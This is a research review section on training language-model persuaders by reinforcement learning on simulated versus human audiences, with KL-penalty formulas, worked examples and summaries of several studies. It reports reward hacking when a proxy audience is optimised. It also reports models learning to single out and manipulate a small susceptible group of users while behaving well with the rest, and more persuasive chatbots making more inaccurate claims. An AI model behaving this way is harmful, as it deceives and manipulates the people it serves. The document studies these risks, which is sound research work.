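### The objective and its solution

Treat each tactic as an action the persuader can choose, with its persuasion rate as the reward. The policy is then a list of shares, such as 30% moving stories and 70% statistics. A developer could simply maximise the average reward, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that this can collapse a language model onto a few high-scoring replies that exploit errors in the reward. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

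objective = Σ pᵢrᵢ − β Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of tactic i before training, pᵢ is its share after training, and rᵢ is its reward. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the shares haven't changed and grows as they move away from their starting values. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that change.

At the best policy, shifting a little share from one tactic to another makes no difference to the objective. This requires rᵢ − β ln(pᵢ / sᵢ) to be the same for every tactic, and rearranging gives the solution:

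pᵢ ∝ sᵢ × exp(rᵢ / β)

Each tactic's new share is proportional to its old share times exp(reward/β). Dymetman (2026) proves in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that this solution is unique, and notes that the formula was familiar in statistical physics and control theory before researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

If one tactic persuades 10 percentage points more often than another, training with β = 0.1 multiplies its frequency relative to the other's by 2.7. With β = 1, the factor is only 1.1, so a smaller β means heavier training.

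The trained policy depends only on the differences in reward between tactics. If a simulated user is 20 points too easy to persuade with every tactic, training produces the same policy as it would with an accurate one, because the extra 20 points cancel out when the tactics' shares are scaled to add up to 100%. Exaggerated differences do change the policy, and doubling all of them has the same effect as halving β.

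### Light and heavy training

Now let the reward be mᵢ, the tactic's persuasion rate with models, and let hᵢ be its rate with people. When β is large, exp(mᵢ/β) is close to 1 + mᵢ/β, so the new shares are approximately:

pᵢ ≈ sᵢ × (1 + (mᵢ − average m) / β)

Multiplying each change in share by hᵢ and adding up gives the change in success with people:

gain with people ≈ Cov(m, h) / β = r × σₘ × σₕ / β

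The covariance, the correlation r and the standard deviations σₘ and σₕ all weight the tactics by their starting shares. Light training on models improves persuasion of people if the tactics that move models more than average also tend to move people more than average, and worsens it if those tactics tend to move people less than average.

The same rule holds later in training, but the covariance has to be recalculated under the current policy. Gaikwad (2025) states the identity in this form in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, an unreviewed working paper.

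In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a more general version that doesn't depend on β or on the objective. For any fixed property of a model's replies, the change in its average during a training step equals its covariance with the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. This is the Price equation from biology, which explains how breeders who select foxes only for tameness can also get floppy ears. Likewise, training a persuader on simulated users changes its success with real people without rewarding that success.

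Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The models did not learn to follow suggestions that were right 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The sum of the covariances over training matched the measured changes to within about 3 percentage points. The researchers say the equation accounts for changes but does not forecast them, because the covariance can change at every step. A forecast for a list of tactics is possible only if their persuasion rates stay fixed.

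Under very heavy training, covariance no longer matters. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the tactic with the highest reward among those the starting policy uses at all. The policy's success rate with people is then that tactic's success rate with people, even if models and people respond completely differently to all the others.

### A worked example with four tactics

The rough ChangeMyView rates from Chen and colleagues can show how large these effects are. The persuader starts by using four tactics equally often and trains with β = 0.1, once on the people's rates and once on the models' average rates.

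| Tactic | Rate with people | Rate with models | Share at start | Share after training on people | Share after training on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathos alone | 41.67% | 24.34% | 25% | 14% | 1% |
| Ethos alone | 30.77% | 29.65% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| Ethos and pathos | 42.86% | 49.08% | 25% | 16% | 15% |
| Logos, pathos and ethos | 57.08% | 65.93% | 25% | 65% | 81% |

For example, after training on models, the weight of pathos alone is exp(2.434) = 11.4 and the weight of all three together is exp(6.593) = 730. The four weights add up to 896, so pathos alone has a share of 1.3% and all three together have a share of 81.5%.

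Purely emotional appeals almost disappear when the persuader trains on models, but its success with people still rises from 43% to 54%, compared with 51% when it trains on people. Training on models does better because success rates vary more across tactics with models (a standard deviation of 16 points, compared with 9 for people), so the same β concentrates the policy more on the most successful tactics. The KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.80 after training on models, twice the 0.40 after training on people.

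The comparison is fairer if both policies move equally far. If β is lowered to about 0.06 when training on people, the divergence is the same 0.80, and the policy persuades people 54.5% of the time, compared with 54.2% after training on models. Training on people cannot do worse in this comparison, because the formula gives the policy that persuades people most often for a given divergence.

The correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.83, so if light training on models and light training on people shift the tactics by the same small amount, training on models would achieve 83% of the improvement available from training on people. Heavy training on models would lose nothing here, because the combination of all three works best on both audiences.

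A developer who tested only on simulated users would overestimate the improvement, though. The success rate rises by 20 points with simulated users, from 42% to 62%, but by only 11 points with people.

### How far to trust the numbers

The calculation treats the rates as effects of the tactics, but the forum's writers chose their own tactics, and the combination of all three probably succeeds partly because those replies are longer. It also ignores differences between people. A real persuader could learn to use emotion on those who respond to it and evidence on the rest, and we can't tell from the average rates how much that would help. The list also leaves out logos alone, the most common kind of reply.

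Sampling error affects some results much more than others. The interval for pathos alone with people ran from 30% to 54%. Training on people would give it a share of 5% at the low end and 36% at the high end, so the 14% in the table is very uncertain. The correlation is just as uncertain. If the true rate for ethos alone were 58%, the top of an interval based on 13 replies, the correlation would fall from 0.83 to 0.33. Even without errors in the rates, two unrelated sets of four scores would have a correlation of at least 0.83, positive or negative, about 17% of the time.

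The 54% success rate after training on models is more reliable, because that policy uses the one tactic with a large sample 81% of the time. Changing only the success rate of ethos, to 58%, would raise the overall rate by less than a percentage point.

Training usually scores individual replies, and models' judgments match people's much less closely on these than on the four averages. GLM-4.7 accepted 32.5% of the replies in the Reddit sample, and 59% of those had changed the poster's mind. Gemini accepted far more, and 53% of those had. If training kept all the accepted replies in their original proportions, the share that changed the poster's mind would rise from 50% to 59% with GLM-4.7 or 53% with Gemini.

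The formula predicts this for very heavy training with a yes-or-no reward. In practice, the policy may keep only a few of the accepted replies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal policy exactly, a small β pushes it to concentrate on fewer and fewer of the rewarded outputs. Success with people would then depend on which replies the policy kept, and 41% of the replies GLM-4.7 accepted had failed with people.

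### A tactic that works only on models

Changing one number in the example reverses the result. Suppose ethos alone persuaded models 90% of the time instead of 29.65%, while its rate with people stayed at 30.77%. After training on models with β = 0.1, ethos alone would make up 90% of the tactics used, and success with people would fall from 43% to 33%. The correlation before training would be −0.26, so a developer who measured it then would have a warning.

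A tactic that starts out rare gives less warning. The table adds a fifth tactic, which persuades models 95% of the time and people 10% of the time and starts with a share of 1%, and shows what happens as β falls. These rates are invented, but one simulated persuadee showed a similar weakness when the script that only repeated its conclusion moved it from 3% to 92%. The last column gives the correlation between the models' and people's rates, weighted by the tactics' shares at each β.

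| β | Share of the fifth tactic | Success with models | Success with people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 43% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 2% | 46% | 44% | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 59% | 46% | −0.09 |
| 0.1 | 38% | 74% | 38% | −0.80 |
| 0.05 | 93% | 93% | 13% | −0.99 |

Success with people rises until β reaches about 0.2, where the correlation passes through zero, and then falls, while success with models keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same rise and possible fall when a system optimises a stand-in for its real goal. The correlation of 0.64 before training was accurate, but only for a policy that hardly ever used the fifth tactic.

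*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this breakdown. The proxy reward must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. By this definition, the persuader in the table is hacking its reward at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.2, although its success with people has already begun to fall at 0.2.

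Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a strong enough penalty for leaving the starting policy guarantees an improvement in the true reward, and that a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. They recommend replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes growth in rare tactics much more heavily. For a list of tactics, the chi-squared divergence is Σ (pᵢ − sᵢ)² / sᵢ. When the fifth tactic grows from 1% to 38%, that change adds about 1.4 to the KL divergence but about 13 to the chi-squared divergence.

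### The starting policy

The formula multiplies the exponential by each tactic's old share, so a tactic that starts out rare needs a higher persuasion rate to catch up. With β = 0.1, a tactic that starts with a tenth of another's share needs a persuasion rate 23 percentage points higher to finish level with it, and one that starts with a hundredth needs a rate 46 points higher. Soubki and colleagues point out that a tactic that never occurs in the persuader's output cannot grow.

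Language models do not start out using every persuasion tactic equally often. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The conversations began with questions based on 40 Reddit posts about politics, marketing, mental health and everyday puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, labelled each reply with up to three of the 40 persuasion techniques listed by Zeng and colleagues. For comparison, the researchers labelled 372 popular human comments on the same posts.

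Without being told to persuade, the models used logical appeals in 68.9% of their turns, compared with 22.6% of the human comments. The models also used more evidence and far more framing. People appealed more often to negative emotions, by 10 percentage points, and to the experience of non-experts, by 8 points. The models rarely or never used social norms or time pressure, and only the human comments contained threats. Models told to be persuasive relied on logic even more, in 77.4% of cases, and mostly stopped inviting users to reflect for themselves.

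The labels have a precision of only about 60% for both models and people. Model replies also tend to be long, which leaves more room for any technique. Neither problem seems likely to explain the 46-point gap in logical appeals, but small differences between techniques are unreliable. The audit did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone.

The models' tactics also varied with the subject. In conversations about mental health, they offered encouragement in 53.1% of turns, compared with 19.6% overall. A persuader trained on health advice could therefore start with a very different mix of tactics from one trained on politics.

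The models also differed in their tactics, with Claude Sonnet 4 using logic and evidence more than the average model and Qwen3 making more appeals to positive emotions. Since the transfer rule weights tactics by their starting shares, training with the same simulated user could work well for one of these models and poorly for another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about reward models in general, and finds that training is slow even with an accurate reward model if it gives a persuader's replies nearly equal scores. A persuader that answers almost everything with logic may face this problem, because the simulated user has few different tactics to choose between.

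The starting policy can also hide the effect of the audience. If the persuader in the worked example began by using pathos alone 1% of the time and each of the other three tactics 33% of the time, training would reduce the share of pathos alone to 0.5% with people as the audience and 0.04% with models. Both persuaders would seem to have learned to avoid purely emotional appeals, even though they rarely used them before training. Isolating the audience's effect requires training two copies of the same persuader, one on people and one on simulated users, and comparing each with the starting policy.

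## Persuaders trained on simulated audiences and on human responses

Several groups have trained persuaders by reinforcement learning with a language model as the audience. The training raises scores against the model that supplied the reward, and usually against other models too. Most of these projects did not test whether it also helps persuade people.

### Rewarding each change in agreement

In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained two persuaders with 3 billion parameters each, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. They took topics from ChangeMyView and used a larger Qwen model to play a persuadee who initially opposed the claim.

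After each exchange, the persuadee rated its agreement with the claim from 0 to 4, then did the same for the opposite claim. The two ratings give a score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

A persuadee that agreed with both statements would score 0.5, so the persuader gains nothing from one that says yes to every question. The formula does not correct for deference to the persuader, though, because a persuadee that adopts the persuader's view out of politeness will also reject the opposite claim.

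The reward for a rise is the share of the remaining distance that the persuader covered:

reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before)

Moving the persuadee's score from 0.5 to 0.75 gives a reward of 0.5, and so does the smaller step from 0.75 to 0.875. A fall in the score gives a negative reward, scaled by how far the score could have fallen. The training objective also penalises movement away from the starting policy, as in the formula for trained tactics.

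ToMAP adds two aids to this reward. The persuader lists three objections the persuadee might have, and a small classifier estimates how strongly the persuadee holds each one. The objections and estimates both go into the persuader's prompt. Han and colleagues also trained versions on the reward alone, so readers can separate the effect of the training from that of the aids.

The table shows how far three persuadees moved after three turns on each side, in points out of 100. The figures are averages over three sets of topics, calculated from the published results. Only Qwen2.5 was used in the training.

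| Persuader | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen, reward alone | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, reward alone | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

In the second row, the Qwen persuader gained 6 points with the persuadee it trained on but lost 5 with Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The loss appeared in all three sets of topics. With the aids, it roughly regained its original level against Phi-4. The Llama persuader had the same reward and training persuadee, yet it gained 9 or 10 points with all three models. How well training transfers therefore depends on the persuader's starting policy as well as on the audience.

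Han and colleagues report that the Qwen version of ToMAP beat GPT-4o by 39%, averaged over the three persuadees. GPT-4o, which had no training for the task, still did better against Phi-4, scoring about 24 points to ToMAP's 22.

The persuader that trained on the reward alone also repeated itself more as training went on, although the reward included a penalty for repetition. Up to 12% of its eight-word sequences overlapped with its previous turn. Training would encourage repetition if it swayed the training persuadee, as it swayed the simulated persuadee of Moore, Goodman and colleagues. But reinforcement learning often makes a model's output less varied, so the repetition may have had nothing to do with the audience. When Han and colleagues extended the conversations to ten turns, the persuader's lead over the untrained model shrank to about one point, while ToMAP led by nearly 12.

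GPT-4o labelled the tactics. ToMAP looked for common ground more often than the untrained Qwen persuader, conceded more points and answered more objections in advance. It used fewer rhetorical flourishes, social appeals and appeals to authority, and slightly more evidence. Conceding points was also associated with success among real ChangeMyView posters, so these habits might also work on people. However, ToMAP's prompt includes a list of objections, so it will naturally address them. A comparison with the version trained on the reward alone would show how much of the change came from the persuadee's reactions.

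People in this project only read and judged conversations. Their judgments of the persuadee's final position in 100 conversations matched the model's own rating 78% of the time (a kappa of 0.725). Han and colleagues take this as support for using models as persuadees. The agreement shows that the model's words usually matched its rating, but not whether the same arguments would have persuaded the readers.

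### Rewarding the probability of a yes

A reward given only at the end of a conversation cannot show which turn went wrong. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) address this by measuring the persuadee after every turn. Their persuader is a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and their persuadee is a Qwen model with 14 billion.

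After each of the persuadee's replies, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds a yes-or-no question. There are three:

- Has the persuader understood what worries me?
- Is the persuader persuasive?
- Am I more open to the proposal than I was?

For each of the three questions, the software takes the probability that the persuadee would begin its answer with "yes" and subtracts the probability of "no", without waiting for a written answer. It then averages the three results. The reward is half of the change in this average since the previous turn, so a rise from −0.2 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.3. The software then discards the copy, so the questions never influence the rest of the conversation.

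Liu and colleagues call this average the persuadee's implicit belief. It is still an answer to a question, but on a finer scale than a rating from 0 to 4. One of the three questions also has the persuadee rate the persuader, and in people such ratings only loosely predict changes of opinion.

The score also depends on the outcome, with 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for refusal. A judge model adds or subtracts up to 2 points for strategy.

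The persuader trained on the full reward won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, which ranged from medical advice to family disputes. The persuader trained without the three questions did so in 35.8%, and the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 25.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The extra acceptances came mainly from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision, since refusals did not become rarer.

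Doubling the weight on the three questions undid the gain. The persuadee's implicit belief ended just as favourable, but full acceptance was only 30%. Training on the questions alone gave 19.2%. Shifting the persuadee's implicit belief and getting it to agree are different skills even in a simulation, much as belief and compliance can differ in people. Each weight had a single training run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

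The trained persuader opened with a question about the persuadee's concerns in about 80% of conversations. In the middle turns, it offered detailed plans and asked for a decision. Throughout, it gave evidence and reminded the persuadee that they were free to choose. The untrained version offered fewer concrete plans.

This sequence closely follows the rules that Liu and colleagues wrote for the simulated persuadee. Each persuadee has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to its identity or a dislike of pressure. Before deciding, it checks whether the conversation has stalled, whether the persuader has made a concrete request, whether the request violates its values and whether its concerns have been met. If the persuader uses the same strategy more than twice without progress, the persuadee becomes permanently immune to it. These rules therefore reward a persuader that asks about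 concerns, varies its approach and then makes a specific request.

The rules draw on psychological research, so people may reward the same behaviour. But persuaders may need it less with people. In the game with hidden facts, o3 persuaded about half of the people while asking them almost no questions.

To test transfer, Liu and colleagues replaced the persuadee with models the persuader had not encountered. On 60 of the scenarios, the trained persuader's rate of full acceptance was 52% with the original Qwen model, 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. It beat the untrained persuaders it was compared with in each case. The new models played the same characters under the same rules, so the test shows that the policy still works when a different model plays the persuadee. Changing the characters and rules would be a harder test, and real people are not assigned either.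 Liu and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to people remains an open question.

### Persuadees with different habits of reasoning

A persuader can prepare for an unknown audience by training on a varied one. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, built a varied audience from equations that psychologists and economists use to describe how people revise beliefs. The persuader plays a prosecutor who presents, over three rounds, evidence from a real trial at the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. GPT-5-mini plays the court and is instructed to follow the equation its prompt specifies.

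A Bayesian court multiplies its prior odds of guilt by the strength of the evidence. Grether's model, one of the alternatives, adds two exponents:

new odds = (strength of evidence)^β × (prior odds)^α

If the prior odds are even and the evidence is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent, a Bayesian court (α and β both 1) raises its probability of guilt from 50% to 80%. A court with β = 0.5 underreacts and moves to 67%, while one with β = 2 overreacts and moves to 94%. Other simulated courts stay close to their first opinion, discount evidence that contradicts it or favour evidence that forms a coherent story.

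The reward was the rise in the court's belief in guilt, which started at 50%. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models, either on Bayesian courts only or on a mixture of courts. They tested the models on a similar mixture and on courts that followed Grether's model, with exponents fitted to the verdicts of 446 real court sessions. The figures are average rises in points.

| Persuader | Mixed courts: untrained | Mixed courts: trained on Bayesians | Mixed courts: trained on mixture | Fitted courts: trained on Bayesians | Fitted courts: trained on mixture |
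|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 28.6 | 40.6 | 45.5 | 25.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.8 | 39.7 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 34.4 |
| Mistral | 36.1 | 44.5 | 45.6 | 41.9 | 39.0 |

Training on persuadees who reason in different ways helped Llama and Qwen a little with mixed courts and a lot with fitted ones. Mistral showed no reliable gain with mixed courts and did slightly worse with fitted ones. Overall, the results favour this kind of training, at least if nobody knows how the eventual audience reasons.

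The fitted courts come closer to real human decisions than anything else in these three projects. But they are still GPT-5-mini with two numbers in its prompt, and the fitting relied on another model's estimates of how strong the evidence was. Crowdworkers checked a sample of the evidence ratings used in training, but no person acted as the court.

It is also doubtful that the simulated courts reasoned as instructed. The Mistral persuader trained on Bayesians moved the Bayesian court from a 50% belief in guilt to certainty in almost every test. A court that reasoned correctly would have been less certain, because the Old Bailey acquitted many defendants and a prosecutor chooses how to present the case. A persuader trained on such a court learns partly how GPT-5-mini responds to an equation in its prompt.

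In examples that Cheng and colleagues examined, the persuaders trained on the mixture stressed causal links between pieces of evidence, anticipated counterarguments and handled weak evidence more carefully. The researchers tested transfer to new reasoning habits, but the same model played the court throughout, so the results provide no evidence about transfer to other models.

The target's reasoning habits also affect how dangerous a persuader appears. In a separate test, models played two games. In one, a con artist faced a target with $100, and in the other, the persuader had to get its target to use a secret word. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to targets prompted to be Bayesian but often succeeded against others, so a developer who tested it only on Bayesian targets would have underestimated the risk.

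### Simulated users who are easy to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users, the equivalent of a thumbs-up, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with the rest.

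A made-up example shows why training can favor manipulating only susceptible users. Suppose a manipulative reply raises approval by 0.5 among the 2% of users who are susceptible and lowers it by 0.1 among everyone else. Using it on everyone changes average approval by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.1 = −0.088, so training would discourage it. Using it only on the susceptible users raises the average by 0.01.

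Being rare does not protect these users in the long run either. If the persuader can tell users apart, the formula for the trained policy applies to each kind of user separately and does not include the group's size, so the best policy towards a group is the same whether it makes up 2% of users or half. A small group does slow the learning, because it gives the persuader fewer examples.

The experiment shows what training does if such users exist and their writing reveals them. The researchers chose how many of these users to include, so the experiment cannot show how many real people are like them. It also cannot show how well a model could recognise such people or whether the same manipulation would work on them.

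### Choosing replies with human data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used real people's reactions instead in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), which covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, then rated the statement again. The effect of a conversation is the difference from a control group that had no such conversation.

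Each model was randomly assigned one of eight prompts, so differences in persuasion between the prompts show the effects of the instructions. The most persuasive prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts for moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and for deep canvassing, which invites people to reflect on their experiences, did worse than the basic instruction.

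The researchers used another 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to train a version of the same model to predict how far a person's belief would change at each turn. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and this reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect to send to the person.

The filter raised the effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, from 7.3 to about 9.6. This gain is in addition to any effect of the prompt, because the reward model chose only among replies to the same prompt. With the filter, the smaller Llama (8 billion parameters) was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For the companies' own models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the filter added an average of only 0.6 points to a base of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the filter has less to choose from.

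Filtering is a mild form of optimisation, because choosing the best of 12 replies can make any given reply at most 12 times as common. In the earlier worked example, such a filter could raise the fifth tactic, which worked only on models, from 1% to about 11%, compared with 93% after heavy training. The results therefore show the effect of light optimisation on human data. A reward model fitted to human data is still a simulated audience, and a persuader trained on it for long enough might find replies that score well but persuade nobody.

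Hackenburg and colleagues also tried adding personal information to both the prompt and the training, which increased persuasion by an average of 0.4 points. Tailoring a message therefore seems to matter little on average, but it could still have a large effect on a small group, like the susceptible users in the earlier experiment. For example, the average would also rise by about 0.4 points if 2% of people moved 21 points further and everyone else moved no further.

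### More facts and less accuracy

Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion in people. The reward model also favoured claims, adding 1.15 of them per conversation for the Llama models and 0.3 for the companies' models in the last of the three experiments.

The number of claims explains only part of the reward model's success. At 0.3 points per claim, 1.15 more claims should add about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.3. The remaining gain of about two points must come from something else, perhaps from which claims the replies contained or how well they answered the person. A claim might also be worth a different amount in filtered replies than in the comparison between prompts, but it would have to be worth more than six times as much to explain the whole gain.

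A model with web search rated about 81% of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Greater persuasiveness usually came with lower accuracy. The table gives the changes in points, with those not reliably different from zero in parentheses.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering Llama's replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
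| Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations | (+0.3) | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the larger Llama to make up information | (−0.7) | −2.5 |

The prompt for facts also lowered the accuracy of the newer GPT-4o's claims, from 78% under the other prompts to 62%.

Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards treating the errors as a by-product. On this account, a model that has to produce many facts runs out of true ones, and people are persuaded by the quantity. The last row of the table supports this only weakly, because the instruction to make things up changed the share of false claims by just 2.5 points. Stronger support comes from conversations with the same number of claims, among which those with more false claims were no more persuasive. In Anthropic's experiment, the most persuasive prompt allowed invented evidence, but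 it may have worked by letting the model offer more evidence of any kind.

Combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people by an estimated 15.9 points. Such conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in a typical condition. A participant would read nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. A reward based on how far people move does not penalize inaccurate claims, though nobody rewarded the persuaders for making them.

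### Training on arguments that people have rated

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, changed the persuader itself and then tested it on 835 Americans. They began with a small Llama model that other developers had altered to refuse less, and trained it in three stages:

1. It learned to imitate web pages about conspiracy theories, which removed its remaining refusals to write persuasive text.
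2. It learned to imitate the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 experiment.
3. It learned from pairs of those arguments to prefer the one that had moved its reader further.

Each participant read texts from one source on ten political questions. The average change on the study's agreement scale was 0.06 for a neutral text, 0.10 after the first stage, 0.18 after the second and 0.19 after the third. The second stage made a reliable difference of 0.30 standard deviations, and the third made almost no difference (0.03).

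This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that imitation did not help and human reactions did. The models' different starting points explain much of the discrepancy. Hackenburg and colleagues taught imitation to models that could already hold a normal conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues taught it to a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website. Almost any training on well-formed arguments might have improved that model. The second stage also used the arguments regardless of how well they had worked, so readers' reactions played no part until the third stage.

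Noise in the readers' ratings probably explains why the third stage failed. The correlation between readers of the same argument was only about 0.2. If one argument moved its reader three points further than another argument moved a different reader, the expected difference between the arguments themselves is therefore about 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, and the rest is a difference between readers. Many of the "better" arguments in the pairs were probably no better. Each of the 56,283 conversations behind the *Science* project is also noisy, but there are far more of them to average over.

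Dalmiere and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to persuade and gave it each participant's profile, but its texts had no more effect than the neutral ones. In the *Science* project, a single message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points out of 100. The Dalmiere study was not preregistered, and its measure may have been less sensitive.

### From model judges to human judges

In one early case, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested people with persuaders optimised on a model. They had two models argue for different answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. They made the models more persuasive to a model judge, without telling the debaters which answer was right, and then had both models and people choose between the answers.

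| Judge | Without a debate | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% correct | 76% correct |
| People | 60% correct | 88% correct |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points for both model and human judges. But these figures compare debate with no debate, so they don't show how much of the human gain came from making the debaters more persuasive.

Debate also differs from ordinary persuasion in a way that matters for transfer, because two equally skilled debaters oppose each other. A trick that works for either side helps both and largely cancels out. This leaves an advantage for the debater whose position the text supports. A lone persuader trained on a simulated user has no opponent to expose its tricks. This may be why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive political chatbots told people more falsehoods.

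### A trial that would settle the question

Han et al., Liu et al., Cheng et al., and Williams et al. trained persuaders on simulated audiences, and none measured whether people's attitudes changed. Hackenburg et al. measured people's attitudes but trained their persuaders on human responses. A direct test needs both kinds of training in one experiment.

An inexpensive first experiment could reuse the filter from the *Science* project. Researchers would show each of the persuader's messages from the project's recorded conversations to a simulated user, which would report its belief before and after. They would then train two reward models on the same messages, one to predict the real person's change in belief and the other to predict the simulated user's. In new conversations, the persuader would write 12 replies at each turn, and researchers would randomly assign each participant to have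 the reply picked by the first reward model, by the second, or at random. The two reward-model conditions would differ only in the source of the reactions used for training.

The result would be the gain over random choice from using the simulated user's picks, divided by the gain from using the human picks. This ratio would not fall if the simulated user exaggerated all its reactions equally. A ratio near 1 would mean that simulated users can adequately replace people for light optimisation. A ratio near zero would mean that the model's reactions are no use for predicting people's, and a negative ratio would mean that they are misleading.

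The sample would have to be large. In the *Science* project, human data added 2.3 points with the Llama models. To have an 80% chance of detecting that simulated data achieves only half as much, the trial would need about 4,700 people in each of the three groups. (This assumes that opinions after the conversation have a standard deviation of 20 points once researchers adjust for opinions before it.)

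A second stage should train two copies of the persuader by reinforcement learning, one on each reward model, and test each copy on people at several points during training. This could reveal a tactic that is rare at first but later becomes dominant, which filtering selects too weakly to show.

In both stages, the researchers should check the persuaders' claims and ask participants for their opinions again later. In the *Science* project, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. The researchers should examine the people whose opinions moved furthest as well as the averages. In a group of 4,700, a susceptible 2% would be 94 people, enough for the researchers to notice if a persuader had learned to treat them differently.
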